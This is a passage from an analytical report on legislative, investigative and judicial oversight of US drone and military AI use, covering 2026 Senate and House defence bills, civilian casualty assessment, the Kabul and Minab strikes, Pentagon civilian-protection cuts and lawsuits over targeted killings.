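The condition gave legislators some evidence they had been requesting for months, but it did not restrict the strikes themselves. Hegseth could have complied in full, recovered the travel money and ordered another attack the same day. A legislature that wants to change what the armed forces do has to make funding conditional on their conduct.

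In *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea*, Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, argues that a united Congress could stop lethal attacks on suspected smugglers through the annual defence act. The Coast Guard has long dealt with suspected smugglers by stopping their boats and arresting the crews. A clause in the act could forbid the Pentagon to spend any money on such attacks outside a war that Congress has authorised. It would need a narrow exception for self-defence, because the administration already describes the strikes as defending Americans from drugs and could use a loosely worded exception to continue them.

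### The Senate bills of 2026

Senators introduced several bills on military AI in May and June 2026, hoping to influence the defence act for fiscal 2027. Chris Coons and Reed focused on certifying and testing autonomous weapons. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* also covers semi-autonomous weapons and would establish who is accountable for each attack. Elissa Slotkin proposed a short list of prohibitions. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would create a broad system for supervising military AI. Mark Kelly's bill sets out what commanders and operators must be able to understand and control.

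All six sponsors are Democrats, but Kelly also joined a Republican, Tom Cotton, in proposing that the Pentagon study whether working with AI erodes soldiers' own skills. Any such loss matters because the other bills rely on operators who can tell when the software is wrong.

The table compares the senators' proposals with the defence bills that the two chambers worked on that summer. It is based on Just Security's comparison and the Arms Control Association's account of the Senate text.

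| | Notable proposals in the senators' bills | Senate defence bill | House defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Schiff: a named commander answers for each attack or class of attacks. Kelly: operators must understand the weapon's surroundings | Commanders and operators must be able to supervise, intervene and stop the weapon | The Pentagon must write rules on human responsibility and intervention |
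| Testing | Schiff: tests must include a realistic civilian presence | Tests in realistic conditions, with reviews during design and before fielding | The Pentagon must write requirements for testing and training |
| Records | Kelly: keep records of targeting decisions. Gillibrand: make high-consequence uses open to audit | Keep the data and logic behind target selection | The Pentagon must write rules on auditability and traceability |
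| Incidents | Schiff: central collections of incidents and failures | A central collection of failures and near misses | A programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities |
| Prohibitions | Slotkin: no AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, no AI surveillance of people in the US, no autonomous killing without appropriate human judgement | Similar bans, with less specific wording on surveillance | The Pentagon must set constraints for each category of system |
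| Waivers | Slotkin: the defence secretary may waive the ban on autonomous killing in extraordinary circumstances | No such waiver | Left to the Pentagon's revised policy |

Schiff's named commander addresses the "problem of many hands" that Bovens described, since an investigator would at least know whom to question first. But a commander who answers for a whole class of attacks might sign once for a month of strikes without knowing much about any of them. Gillibrand would send uncertain or anomalous results from the software to a person for further review. That helps when the software registers its own uncertainty, but if it marks a house with high confidence because of an old phone record, the extra review might never happen.

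Slotkin would allow a waiver only if the autonomous weapon's error rate is no higher than that of trained human operators. This is much stricter than the existing rule, which requires only "urgent military need". However, a limit on the error rate does not limit the number of errors. If human operators make 100 attacks a day and get 2 per cent of them wrong, they make two mistakes. An autonomous system with half that error rate makes ten mistakes if it attacks 1,000 targets a day. The secretary could therefore grant a waiver for a weapon that could kill more civilians by mistake than the people it replaced.

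Coons and Reed would exempt some systems from their legal and review requirements, including weapons under continuous human supervision that the secretary judges "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives. Congress would have to receive notice of these weapons' intended use and not object. A committee could therefore allow an exemption by doing nothing, and its members would not have to record an opinion.

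The Senate defence bill includes much of the Coons-Reed text and substantial parts of Kelly's. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes how Kelly added his provision. The bill would write the Pentagon's existing review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by changing a directive. It would also sort systems into two tiers by the risk they pose to soldiers and civilians, and require training in how to question and override AI recommendations. A separate section would require regulations that keep every use of force under an accountable human chain of command.

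The Arms Control Association points out that the same text largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. Republicans, who controlled the committee, accepted the safeguards as part of that package. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary describes allowing a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems as a way to "adopt the future of warfare".

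The Senate's prohibitions look stronger than Slotkin's because they have no waiver, but some are much more precise than others. The ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon is fairly clear, while the ban on autonomous killing "without appropriate human judgment" uses the same flexible term as the Pentagon's directive. Requiring operators to be able to supervise and stop the weapon makes that term more specific, but doesn't specify how much a single decision may cover.

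The House bill would instead require the Pentagon to update its own Directive 3000.09, listing the subjects the update must cover but leaving the answers to the department. The revised policy would have to include AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, which would end the directive's exclusion of separate decision-support software. Just Security's comparison suggests this change is important because most AI likely to affect civilians falls outside the bans. The Senate bill also covers AI used in targeting. A good final law would combine the House's wide definition with the Senate's more specific duties.

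Neither approach would have stopped the boat strikes, because a person chose the targets and the operators could presumably have called off the attacks. Requiring human control does little to stop people from using weapons unlawfully. Just Security adds that the senators' bills focus on the laws of war, but it considers the people on the boats to be civilians killed outside any armed conflict. Human rights law applies there and limits killing much more tightly. The bills also don't limit the pace of attacks.

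### The December text

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the fiscal 2027 defence act on 8 December 2026. It drew on the Senate committee's June bill and the bill the House passed on 22 July. House leaders released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* reported that the two chambers had not resolved every disagreement. The bill still needed approval from both houses and the president's signature, so none of its safeguards was yet law.

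The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would limit cuts to the Reaper fleet, set standards for networked autonomous weapons that defend against small drones, and set autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. Other sections cover the deputy directors and annual reports of the Pentagon's testing office, and an alternative testing route for some weapons programmes. Legislators are thus using the same bill to buy, shape and restrain these weapons.

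The final act's effect on autonomous weapons will depend more on its exact wording than on whether it has a section about them. If it only orders the Pentagon to revise its policy, as the House proposed in July, the department will still decide how strict the policy is. If it keeps the Senate's requirements for testing, records and human supervision, a later defence secretary will have to obey them or ask Congress to change them. Until the act takes effect, the main American rules on autonomy in weapons are still in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite on its own.

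### Germany's decision on armed drones

Germany debated armed drones for years before it had any. In 2018 it agreed to lease five Heron TP drones from Israel. The drones could carry weapons but would arrive unarmed. The coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had agreed that the Bundestag, the German parliament, would decide whether to arm them only after a full discussion of the law and ethics. The defence ministry held public debates in 2020, sent parliament a report and proposed arming the drones.

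In December 2020 the Social Democrats refused to support armed drones. Their co-leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, said that the line between defending soldiers and killing by joystick was extremely thin, and that the public debate had not gone far enough. The Christian Democrats were furious because the debate had already lasted most of a decade. Fritz Felgentreu resigned as the Social Democrats' defence spokesman in protest. Supporters of the drones argued that German soldiers abroad would lack protection that other armies already had.

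The Social Democrats changed their position after the 2021 election, when they formed a government with the Greens and the Free Democrats. Their coalition agreement, reached three months before Russia invaded Ukraine, allowed armed drones and rejected lethal autonomous weapons. The invasion made the decision to arm drones easier, and in April 2022, six weeks after it began, the Bundestag's budget committee released about €150 million for 140 missiles. The conditions of the approval ruled out extrajudicial killings and attacks without a human decision, and limited the drones to missions with a parliamentary mandate.

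The delay forced ministers to explain in public what the weapons were for, and the conditions made it politically risky for a later government to use them differently. The resulting rules were not entirely new, since the ministry had promised in 2020 that a human would make every decision to fire, and German law already required the Bundestag to approve armed missions abroad. American legislators have never held a comparable vote on whether their country should arm its drones.

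A German government needs a parliamentary majority before it acts, whereas opponents of an American military campaign usually need two-thirds of both houses to stop it. German ministries must also submit any contract worth more than €25 million to parliament's budget committee, so a majority can reject a single weapon without endangering the defence budget. In December 2020, one party in the coalition could block the drones just by withholding its support.

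The German system is less adversarial than this makes it sound. The governing parties normally have a majority in the Bundestag, which almost never rejects a mission the government proposes. Much of the restraint happens earlier, when ministers drop or change a plan because their own coalition would not support it. Germany also wanted these drones mainly to protect its troops on approved missions. Its parliament has not had to decide whether to oppose a chancellor who was already using them in a popular campaign against terrorists.

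### Why legislators act or hold back

On 24 June 2011, the House of Representatives voted 295 to 123 against authorising the Libya campaign, then 238 to 180 against restricting its funding. Some members had principled reasons for opposing both measures, including that the funding bill would still have allowed some support for the operation. But rejecting both also served members' political interests, because they could say they had never approved the campaign if it went badly, and nobody could accuse them of having stopped it if it went well.

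Members of Congress take a greater political risk by restraining a weapon than by allowing its use. If Congress bans a kind of strike and a terrorist whom such a strike might have killed later attacks an American city, opponents will blame everyone who voted for the ban. If the strikes continue and kill the wrong people abroad, members are unlikely to lose votes over it. So legislators often prefer measures that express displeasure without making them responsible for the outcome, such as withholding part of a travel budget.

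Party loyalty strengthens this caution. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA* summary says the bill fully authorises Trump's "top defense priorities". It also promises thousands of skilled jobs and faster development of autonomous systems. A member whose district builds drones has an obvious reason to fund them, and members can show voters the benefits of spending much more easily than those of a testing requirement.

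Legislators sometimes want more weapons than the government does. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends almost the same total as the president requested, about $1.07 trillion, but the committee would put about $92 billion more than he requested into areas that include munitions, drones and defences against drones. There may be good military reasons for this, but it makes a threat to withhold money from such weapons less believable.

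Yet some Republicans have been willing to confront the Pentagon when it ignored Congress itself. Wicker signed the letters about the boat strikes, and a Republican-led committee proposed the second restriction on Hegseth's travel. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between lawmakers and the Pentagon before the fiscal 2027 bills. Members can demand documents without saying whether the strikes are right, and can defend the demand as protecting the rights of Congress. This is probably why Congress has pressed harder for the video than for an end to the killing.

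Scandals can also prompt legislators to act, at least for a while. The report of a second strike on survivors and the deaths at the school in Minab gave members specific, conspicuous events to ask about. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gave them a similar occasion to ask about military AI, shortly before the senators introduced their bills. These cases suggest that legislators respond more readily to one shocking incident than to deaths that accumulate steadily, so a campaign that avoids scandal may escape their attention even if it kills more people.

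The annual defence act is the best opportunity for members of Congress who want to restrain these weapons, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades and presidents rarely veto it. A safeguard included in the act can become law without having to pass on its own. But the act is so large that party leaders can easily bargain the safeguard away in private, and members who supported the safeguard will usually still vote for a bill that raises soldiers' pay.

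The November 2026 election will change some of these incentives. Adam Smith, the Democrat due to take over the House Armed Services Committee, promised to investigate the boat strikes, according to Raw Story's *‘Ugly fight’ looms as Dems vow to rip open Hegseth’s deadly secret* (2026). Cassidy and Swick (2026), in *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, had urged the incoming Congress to resume supervising the Pentagon. A committee can issue subpoenas and hold hearings without the president's signature, so the new majority can seek the orders and recordings as soon as it takes control in January. Stopping the strikes by law will still require either enough Republican votes to override a veto or a ban inside a defence bill that Trump is unwilling to veto.

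## How deaths from strikes are counted and investigated

A committee that obtains the video of a strike still needs to know who died in it. In the United States, the armed forces usually investigate first, through an internal inquiry called a civilian harm assessment, which examines whether an attack killed or injured civilians. Reporters and monitoring groups make separate counts, which are often much higher. Some of the worst mistakes became public only because someone outside the military noticed that the two accounts differed.

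### The steps of an assessment

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023) sets the rules for handling reports that an American drone strike has killed civilians. It covers all American military operations, including secret ones. Each regional command is supposed to have a small team, called a civilian harm assessment cell, which collects such reports from its own units, other agencies, aid groups, journalists, social media and local people. The cell needs a date, a time, a specific place and some indication that American forces caused deaths or injuries. If a report lacks any of these details, the cell should try to contact the people who made it.

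The cell then compares the report with the military's records of its operations. If it finds no American attack near that place and time, it can recommend closing the case. A true report can fail at this stage if the neighbours use a local name for the village while the strike log has only coordinates, or if a unit did not log the attack properly. Under the instruction, reviewers should search a wide enough area and period, but the neighbours cannot check whether they did.

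If the records match, the cell or another unit carries out the full assessment, and nobody who took part in the attack may work on it. The assessors must decide whether the attack "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. Commands have traditionally called a report that meets this standard "credible". On paper the standard is not demanding. A report meets it, even without imagery, if there is reason to believe that American forces killed civilians and no stronger reason to believe that they did not. If the neighbours can name the dead and the drone's video shows only a roof, the assessors should accept the report, because the video cannot show that the house was empty.

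The commander, or someone the commander appoints, approves the result or sends it back for more work. The assessors, who had no part in the attack, may therefore work for the person whose campaign they are judging. A finding that civilians died does not mean that anyone broke the law. If credible information points to a crime or a violation of the laws of war, the case goes to other authorities. The command can also open a fuller investigation, acknowledge the deaths or offer the family money. The military calls this an "ex gratia" payment, meaning that the law does not require it and that making it is not an admission of wrongdoing.

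New information can reopen a case. In April 2018 an American air strike near El Burr in Somalia killed a woman and a child, as US Africa Command later acknowledged. Civil society groups sent the command more information, and it re-examined the video and interviewed more people. It concluded in 2025 that the strike had also killed a teenage boy, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026). (The Defense Department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.)

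### Why official and independent counts differ

On 1 July 2016 the Obama administration published its first estimate of deaths from strikes outside war zones, in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. It said 473 strikes from January 2009 to the end of 2015 had killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom that logged every strike it could find, put civilian deaths in the same period at 380 to 801, so its lowest estimate was more than three times the government's highest.

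The administration said that it had intelligence outsiders lacked, and that militants spread false reports of civilian deaths. Both points are plausible. The Bureau relied heavily on press reports from places that few journalists could reach. But the administration gave only one total for seven years, with no breakdown by country, year or strike, so nobody could identify a strike on which it disagreed with the Bureau and ask what it knew. The administration also denied counting every man of military age near a target as a combatant, but outsiders could not check this either.

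The reporters Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal tested the official figures on civilian deaths from air strikes in Iraq by visiting nearly 150 bombed sites for *The Uncounted* (New York Times Magazine, 2017). Their systematic sample covered 103 strikes in three areas that Islamic State had held. They interviewed survivors and local officials, examined debris and studied satellite images. They found that one strike in five had killed civilians, about 31 times the coalition's rate. The American-led coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes, or about one in 157. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, the reporters found no sign of an Islamic State target nearby.

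A sample of three areas cannot give an exact rate for all of Iraq. It included towns, where strikes probably kill civilians more often than strikes on desert positions do. Relatives may also conceal that a dead man was a fighter. But even if the true rate was a quarter of the one Khan and Gopal found, it would still be almost eight times the coalition's. Many of these strikes came from crewed aircraft, but the difficulty of counting the dead is much the same for uncrewed ones.

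The table shows how the methods produce different totals.

| | Military assessors | Independent counters | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Strike logs, aerial video, intercepted messages | Witnesses, graves, hospitals, local press and social media | The military misses people inside buildings; outsiders may blame the wrong air force |
| Men of fighting age | Secret intelligence may link them to an armed group | Relatives and neighbours describe who they were | The same body can count as a militant in one total and a civilian in the other |
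| Weak or conflicting evidence | The death often stays out of the total | The death often appears in the upper end of a range | The official total is lower |

The Pentagon's annual report for 2025 counts 153 civilians killed and 243 injured, all in three air strikes on Yemen that April. Airwars recorded at least 224 civilian deaths in the whole Yemen campaign, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The gap may narrow, because the military was still assessing 15 other incidents in February 2026. The military did not interview witnesses or visit the sites for any of the three strikes it confirmed, saying the area was contested. It also decided that payments to the victims were not appropriate in any of the three cases, and gave no reason.

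The report, which is meant to tell Congress how many people died, also contradicts itself about one of the strikes. Its table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured near Saada on 28 April, while the paragraph underneath lists 47 killed and 68 injured. The paragraph probably reverses the figures by mistake, since the overall totals agree with the table.

More seriously, the annual report leaves out deaths from the attacks on alleged drug boats off Latin America, as CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes. The report counts no civilian casualties in that region. The Pentagon counts only civilians who are legally "protected as such", and it calls its targets at sea "narco-terrorists". A legislator comparing totals from different years therefore has to check whether the definition of a civilian has changed.

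### What the Pentagon's own files contained

In December 2021 the New York Times published journalist Azmat Khan's analysis of 1,311 confidential US military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The newspaper had obtained them through freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, about one in six. Its assessors had visited the site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. None of the documents recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action.

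Some of the rejected reports were presumably wrong. Russian, Syrian and Iraqi aircraft were also bombing the region, and several people may have reported the same deaths. But the files suggest that assessors often rejected a report because they had found no evidence for it after searching mainly their own records. Some closed a case because they could not identify a neighbourhood that an internet search would have located.

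Investigators could hardly have visited territory while Islamic State held it, but they could have telephoned relatives and visited after the group lost it, as Khan did. At the sites she visited, mistaken identification of the target was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the dead and injured. In its own files, the military cited this cause in only 4 per cent of credible cases. If assessors do not find out why a strike went wrong, the next crew is likely to make the same mistake. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an independent assessment by the research organisation RAND, warns that the military sometimes treats accounting for harm as secondary to preventing it, even though assessments help it learn to prevent harm.

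During those years, a congressional committee would have needed the files behind the official totals to find out how little checking went into them. A committee that received only the totals would have believed it was informed.

### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, near the end of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a Reaper crew fired a missile at a white Toyota in a courtyard in Kabul. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Analysts had watched the car for about eight hours and believed its driver was preparing another attack for Islamic State. US Central Command, which oversaw American operations in Afghanistan, announced it had removed an imminent threat. It cited "significant secondary explosions" as a sign that the car had carried explosives, and said it had no indication of civilian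 casualties. Later that day it acknowledged reports of them. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the attack a "righteous strike".

Reporters could reach the courtyard, and The New York Times established that the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. His colleagues explained the stops he had made that day, and a security camera at his office had filmed him loading containers of water into the car. Weapons experts who examined the scene found no evidence of a second large explosion, and The Washington Post's experts also doubted the official version. The Times published its findings on 10 September. A week later the head of Central Command, General Kenneth McKenzie, admitted that the strike was a "tragic mistake" that had killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

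Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the case and concluded in November that confirmation bias and poor communication had led to the strike. The analysts had interpreted whatever the driver did as the behaviour of a bomber. The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, although Said thought the child was easy to miss at the time. He found no negligence or breach of the laws of war. His recommendations included having someone outside the strike team challenge its assumptions before it fires. In December Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish nobody.

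The decision is partly defensible, because analysts who expect punishment for an honest mistake may conceal the next one. But the review blamed a process that senior officers had designed and supervised, and none of those officers faced a penalty. The military also had early evidence of civilian deaths. Central Command's investigation, which the Times obtained in 2023, recorded that analysts had reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike. Within three hours they had concluded that it had killed at least three children, but Milley defended it three days later.

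The military took 19 days to correct its account. The strike hit a capital city full of journalists during a withdrawal that was closely watched around the world, and the dead man had an American employer who could vouch for him. Few other victims have had these advantages. If the same missile had hit a farmer's car in a remote valley, the military would probably still not have corrected its first statement.

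### What reporters and leakers supply, and what they risk

Outsiders can tell assessors what a drone's camera cannot show, such as a driver's job or the names of the children in a house. Insiders can add information such as the orders, the log and what the analysts suspected at the time. Their official channels are a commander, an inspector general or a congressional committee.

In March 2019 an American air strike killed dozens of people at Baghuz in Syria. Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer, thought it might have been a war crime, reported it to investigators and eventually emailed the Senate Armed Services Committee. The public did not hear about the strike until the New York Times described it in November 2021, more than two years later. It took that article to get a general to examine the strike properly. The resulting Pentagon review found no violation of the laws of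 war, so Korsak's suspicion may have been mistaken, but it faulted the way the military had handled reports of the deaths.

Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, leaked secret documents about drone warfare to a journalist, and The Intercept published them in 2015. One set covered an operation in north-eastern Afghanistan. During one five-month period of that operation, nearly nine in ten of the people killed in air strikes were not the intended targets. They were not necessarily civilians, since a man beside a wanted fighter may be a fighter too. But The Intercept's source said that the military labelled unidentified people it had killed as enemies unless evidence later proved otherwise, which would lower official counts of civilian deaths.

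Hale pleaded guilty to one count under the Espionage Act, and in July 2021 a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison. About a month later, the Kabul strike killed ten people by mistake, and no one responsible was even demoted. Governments have a fair case for punishing leaks, because one person cannot reliably judge which documents would help an enemy, and prosecutors said that Hale's disclosures had put the country at risk. But other analysts may be less willing to disclose how strikes go wrong after seeing Hale imprisoned for it and those responsible for the Kabul deaths keep their ranks.

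Wes Bryant, who led civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, lost his job in 2025 after he objected to the dismantling of the programme, according to The Intercept. The current and former officials who described its decline to the news organisation ProPublica would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation. Anonymous sources can start an inquiry, but a committee cannot question them in a hearing, so it needs the documents or a witness who is willing to be named.

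### Published counts and the 2022 plan

When the Obama administration published its total in July 2016, it also issued an executive order requiring the government to publish similar figures every year. The requirement covered strikes outside war zones by any agency, including the CIA. In March 2019 President Trump revoked it but left the rest of the order in place. His administration called the figures superfluous because Congress had since passed its own reporting law.

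A law passed by Congress requires the Pentagon to report annually on civilian casualties, beginning with a 2018 report on operations in 2017. The law is in some ways better than the executive order, since it requires the Pentagon to describe individual incidents and a president cannot revoke it alone. But it covers only the armed forces, so civilian deaths from CIA drone strikes need not appear in any published American total.

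In January 2022, after the Kabul strike and the Times's disclosures, Austin ordered a plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm. The Pentagon issued it that August, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by September 2025. The plan created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, put specialists in the regional commands and called for a single database of incidents. It also provided for "red teams" to argue that a target may not be what the analysts believe. The 2023 instruction made much of this standing policy, and Congress wrote the centre into law. The plan came from the Biden administration, but the work had begun under the first Trump administration, according to the Daily Herald.

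In May 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the committee running the programme did not decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, in the last year of the plan. The programme's system for tracking progress was unreliable, and 14 parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people. Even so, seven of the 11 objectives were mostly complete by February 2025, and the other four were partly complete. The database was due to open in October 2025.

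### The cuts since 2025

Shortly after taking office, Hegseth asked the military's top commanders whether to cut 65 per cent of the civilian-protection programme's staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. Nine commanders chose the first option, which preserved the most, and two rejected all three and asked to keep everything. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, describes this poll and reports that the programme then shrank from slightly under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had said it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists, but by the time of the war with Iran it had one.

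Hegseth mainly argues that restrictions on the use of force make the armed forces less lethal. He promised to end "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The acting secretary of the Army called the programme redundant and wanted Congress to repeal the law behind it. These arguments have some merit. Soldiers can die while headquarters staff debate a target. Commanders already had lawyers and a legal duty to take precautions before the programme existed, and the inspector general found that it had caused some confusion.

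Central Command disagreed, telling Hegseth's staff that the programme had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal". It warned that cuts would make crews more likely to attack the wrong target. Bombing the wrong building wastes a missile and leaves the enemy unharmed, so avoiding such mistakes both spares civilians and helps win the war. The cuts would also save little, since all civilian protection work cost an estimated $80 million a year, about 0.01 per cent of the defence budget.

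The Pentagon asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the requirement to run the centre, but in spring 2026 the law still required both the centre and a working policy on civilian casualties. The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with that policy and recommended a plan to ensure that it did. The under secretary for policy disagreed that a plan was needed. Just Security argues that the same findings show the Pentagon is already breaking the law. It also notes that the new inspector general's past ties to the administration have raised doubts about the office's independence. The inspector general's report is nevertheless quite critical of the Pentagon, and its recommendations remain unresolved.

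The cuts have made it harder to count civilian deaths as well as to prevent them. The Army stopped funding the database before it opened, and the centre's staff fell from 40 to nine. The Intercept reports that after American forces attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to US Southern Command and learned that the command had no means of receiving it. The 2023 instruction requires every such command to give the public a way to report harm, including online.

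The war with Iran put much more strain on the system. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that his command had used 13,629 munitions and was aware of one active investigation into civilian casualties. He also said it could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. An investigation is more formal than an assessment, so the command may have been reviewing other cases less formally. But under the instruction, any information that American forces may have killed civilians should prompt an assessment or an investigation, and a single specialist could not have read hundreds of reports carefully.

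Software could take over part of the work. The centre has built an AI assistant that helps staff analyse where civilians live and work, and in an Army exercise it cut the time needed for such assessments by 97 per cent. The assistant could be useful before an attack if its data are up to date, but the exercise measured speed, and a quick assessment based on old data may be worse than having no assessment.

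In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 per cent of its former size and the level most of the commanders had chosen a year earlier. The centre would move from the Army to the Joint Staff, closer to the Navy and Air Force officers who run most of the bombing. By August the commanders had endorsed the proposal, according to Defense One, but the Pentagon had not announced it.

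### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 180, including at least 123 children. The weapons were Tomahawks, cruise missiles that fly to coordinates loaded before launch, so whoever checks those coordinates has more influence over who dies than anyone watching the missile.

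President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain who was responsible and would accept the Pentagon's findings. The military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, an American official told the Associated Press (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By 11 March, a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

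Most public information about the causes of the Minab school strike comes from leaks. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a source who said Central Command had used target coordinates based on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. The target-preparation system displayed repeated warnings to verify the old data again. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three people who told CNN that officials bypassed these warnings for the sake of "expediency". The Decoder adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

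Officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg that the causes were flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline makes AI sound like the only cause, which the leaks do not support. If the accounts are accurate, the system issued a warning and its users went ahead anyway. AI may have contributed by producing targets faster than people could verify them, but someone still chose not to wait for verification. Some targeting experts want more automation, such as a check of each target against public maps, which might have shown that the building was a school.

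No one can know whether a fully staffed protection programme would have saved the children. Its specialists supported tasks such as keeping lists of places that must not be attacked and arguing with analysts about doubtful targets. Before it lost those specialists, Central Command had predicted more mistaken targets, which makes the link between their loss and the deaths harder to dismiss as hindsight. But a defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's team would have sidelined the centre even at full strength, and commanders who ignored a warning on a screen might also have ignored one from a colleague.

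The investigation looked more independent than most. The Pentagon gave it to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April, lawmakers told reporters. But Central Command, whose conduct was under investigation, then held on to the report, according to Egypt Independent. The remaining staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence were not allowed to examine the strike. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). A separate review of the intelligence was also delayed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

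An inquiry can take months for good reasons, including the need to interview everyone from planners to launch crews and to remove secrets before publication. By summer these reasons had become less convincing. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and senators had already tried to make part of Hegseth's travel money depend on them. In mid-October, seven and a half months after the strike, Bloomberg reported that the document had been nearly finished for months. Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to release it until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). If the Pentagon kept to that plan, Americans elected a new Congress without an official account of the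 deadliest known American attack on children this century.

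## What courts will and will not review

A court can order a government to release a document, pay a family or stop breaking the law. Relatives of people killed by American drones have sued in the United States and Germany. They have lost, and most of the cases ended before any judge decided whether the strike was lawful.

### Four barriers

An American judge may have to dismiss a case about a strike for any of the reasons below. The government often raises several at once and needs only one to succeed.

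| Barrier | What it means | Effect on a case about a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | The person suing must have suffered a real injury, or have the right to sue for someone who has | People who fear that they are on a target list may be unable to prove it |
| Political question doctrine | Judges do not decide matters that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress | They will not judge whether an attack was justified |
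| State secrets privilege | The government may withhold evidence if releasing it would endanger national security | The case ends if it cannot go on without that evidence |
| Immunity | Nobody can sue the United States without Congress's consent, and officials have protections of their own | A relative may have a good claim and nobody to sue |

Congress has allowed many wrongful-death claims against the federal government, but not those that arise in a foreign country, where nearly all drone strikes take place.

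### The al-Awlaki cases

In August 2010, Nasser al-Awlaki asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, an American citizen and al-Qaeda preacher then in Yemen. Judge John Bates dismissed the case, *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, that December.

The father was suing as his son's "next friend", a person who goes to court for someone who cannot. He had to show that Anwar was unable to sue for himself and that he, the father, was truly dedicated to Anwar's interests. Bates found that he had shown neither, according to Georgetown Law's *al-Aulaqi v. Obama (D.D.C. Dec. 7, 2010) (dismissing suit)*. Bates thought Anwar could have surrendered and hired a lawyer, and that Anwar's public statements suggested he wanted nothing from an American court. Bates added that parts of the case raised political questions. Three senior officials had invoked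 the state secrets privilege, but Bates did not need to rule on it.

The point about surrender has some force for a man whom newspapers had named as a target, but none for a citizen who does not know he is being targeted. Opinio Juris' *The Hole in the Heart of Judge Bates’ Al-Aulaqi Decision* (2010) objects that a president could keep the killing of any other American out of court by saying nothing about it.

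A drone strike killed Anwar al-Awlaki and another American, Samir Khan, nearly ten months after the ruling. Two weeks later a second strike killed Anwar's 16-year-old son, Abdulrahman. The families sued senior officials for damages, and in April 2014 Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected the argument that the case raised a political question. She wrote that the power to wage war does not give the government "carte blanche" to take a citizen's life without due process. She found the claim over Anwar's death plausible. The other two claims failed because officials had not targeted Khan or Abdulrahman, and negligence does not violate the constitutional right to due process.

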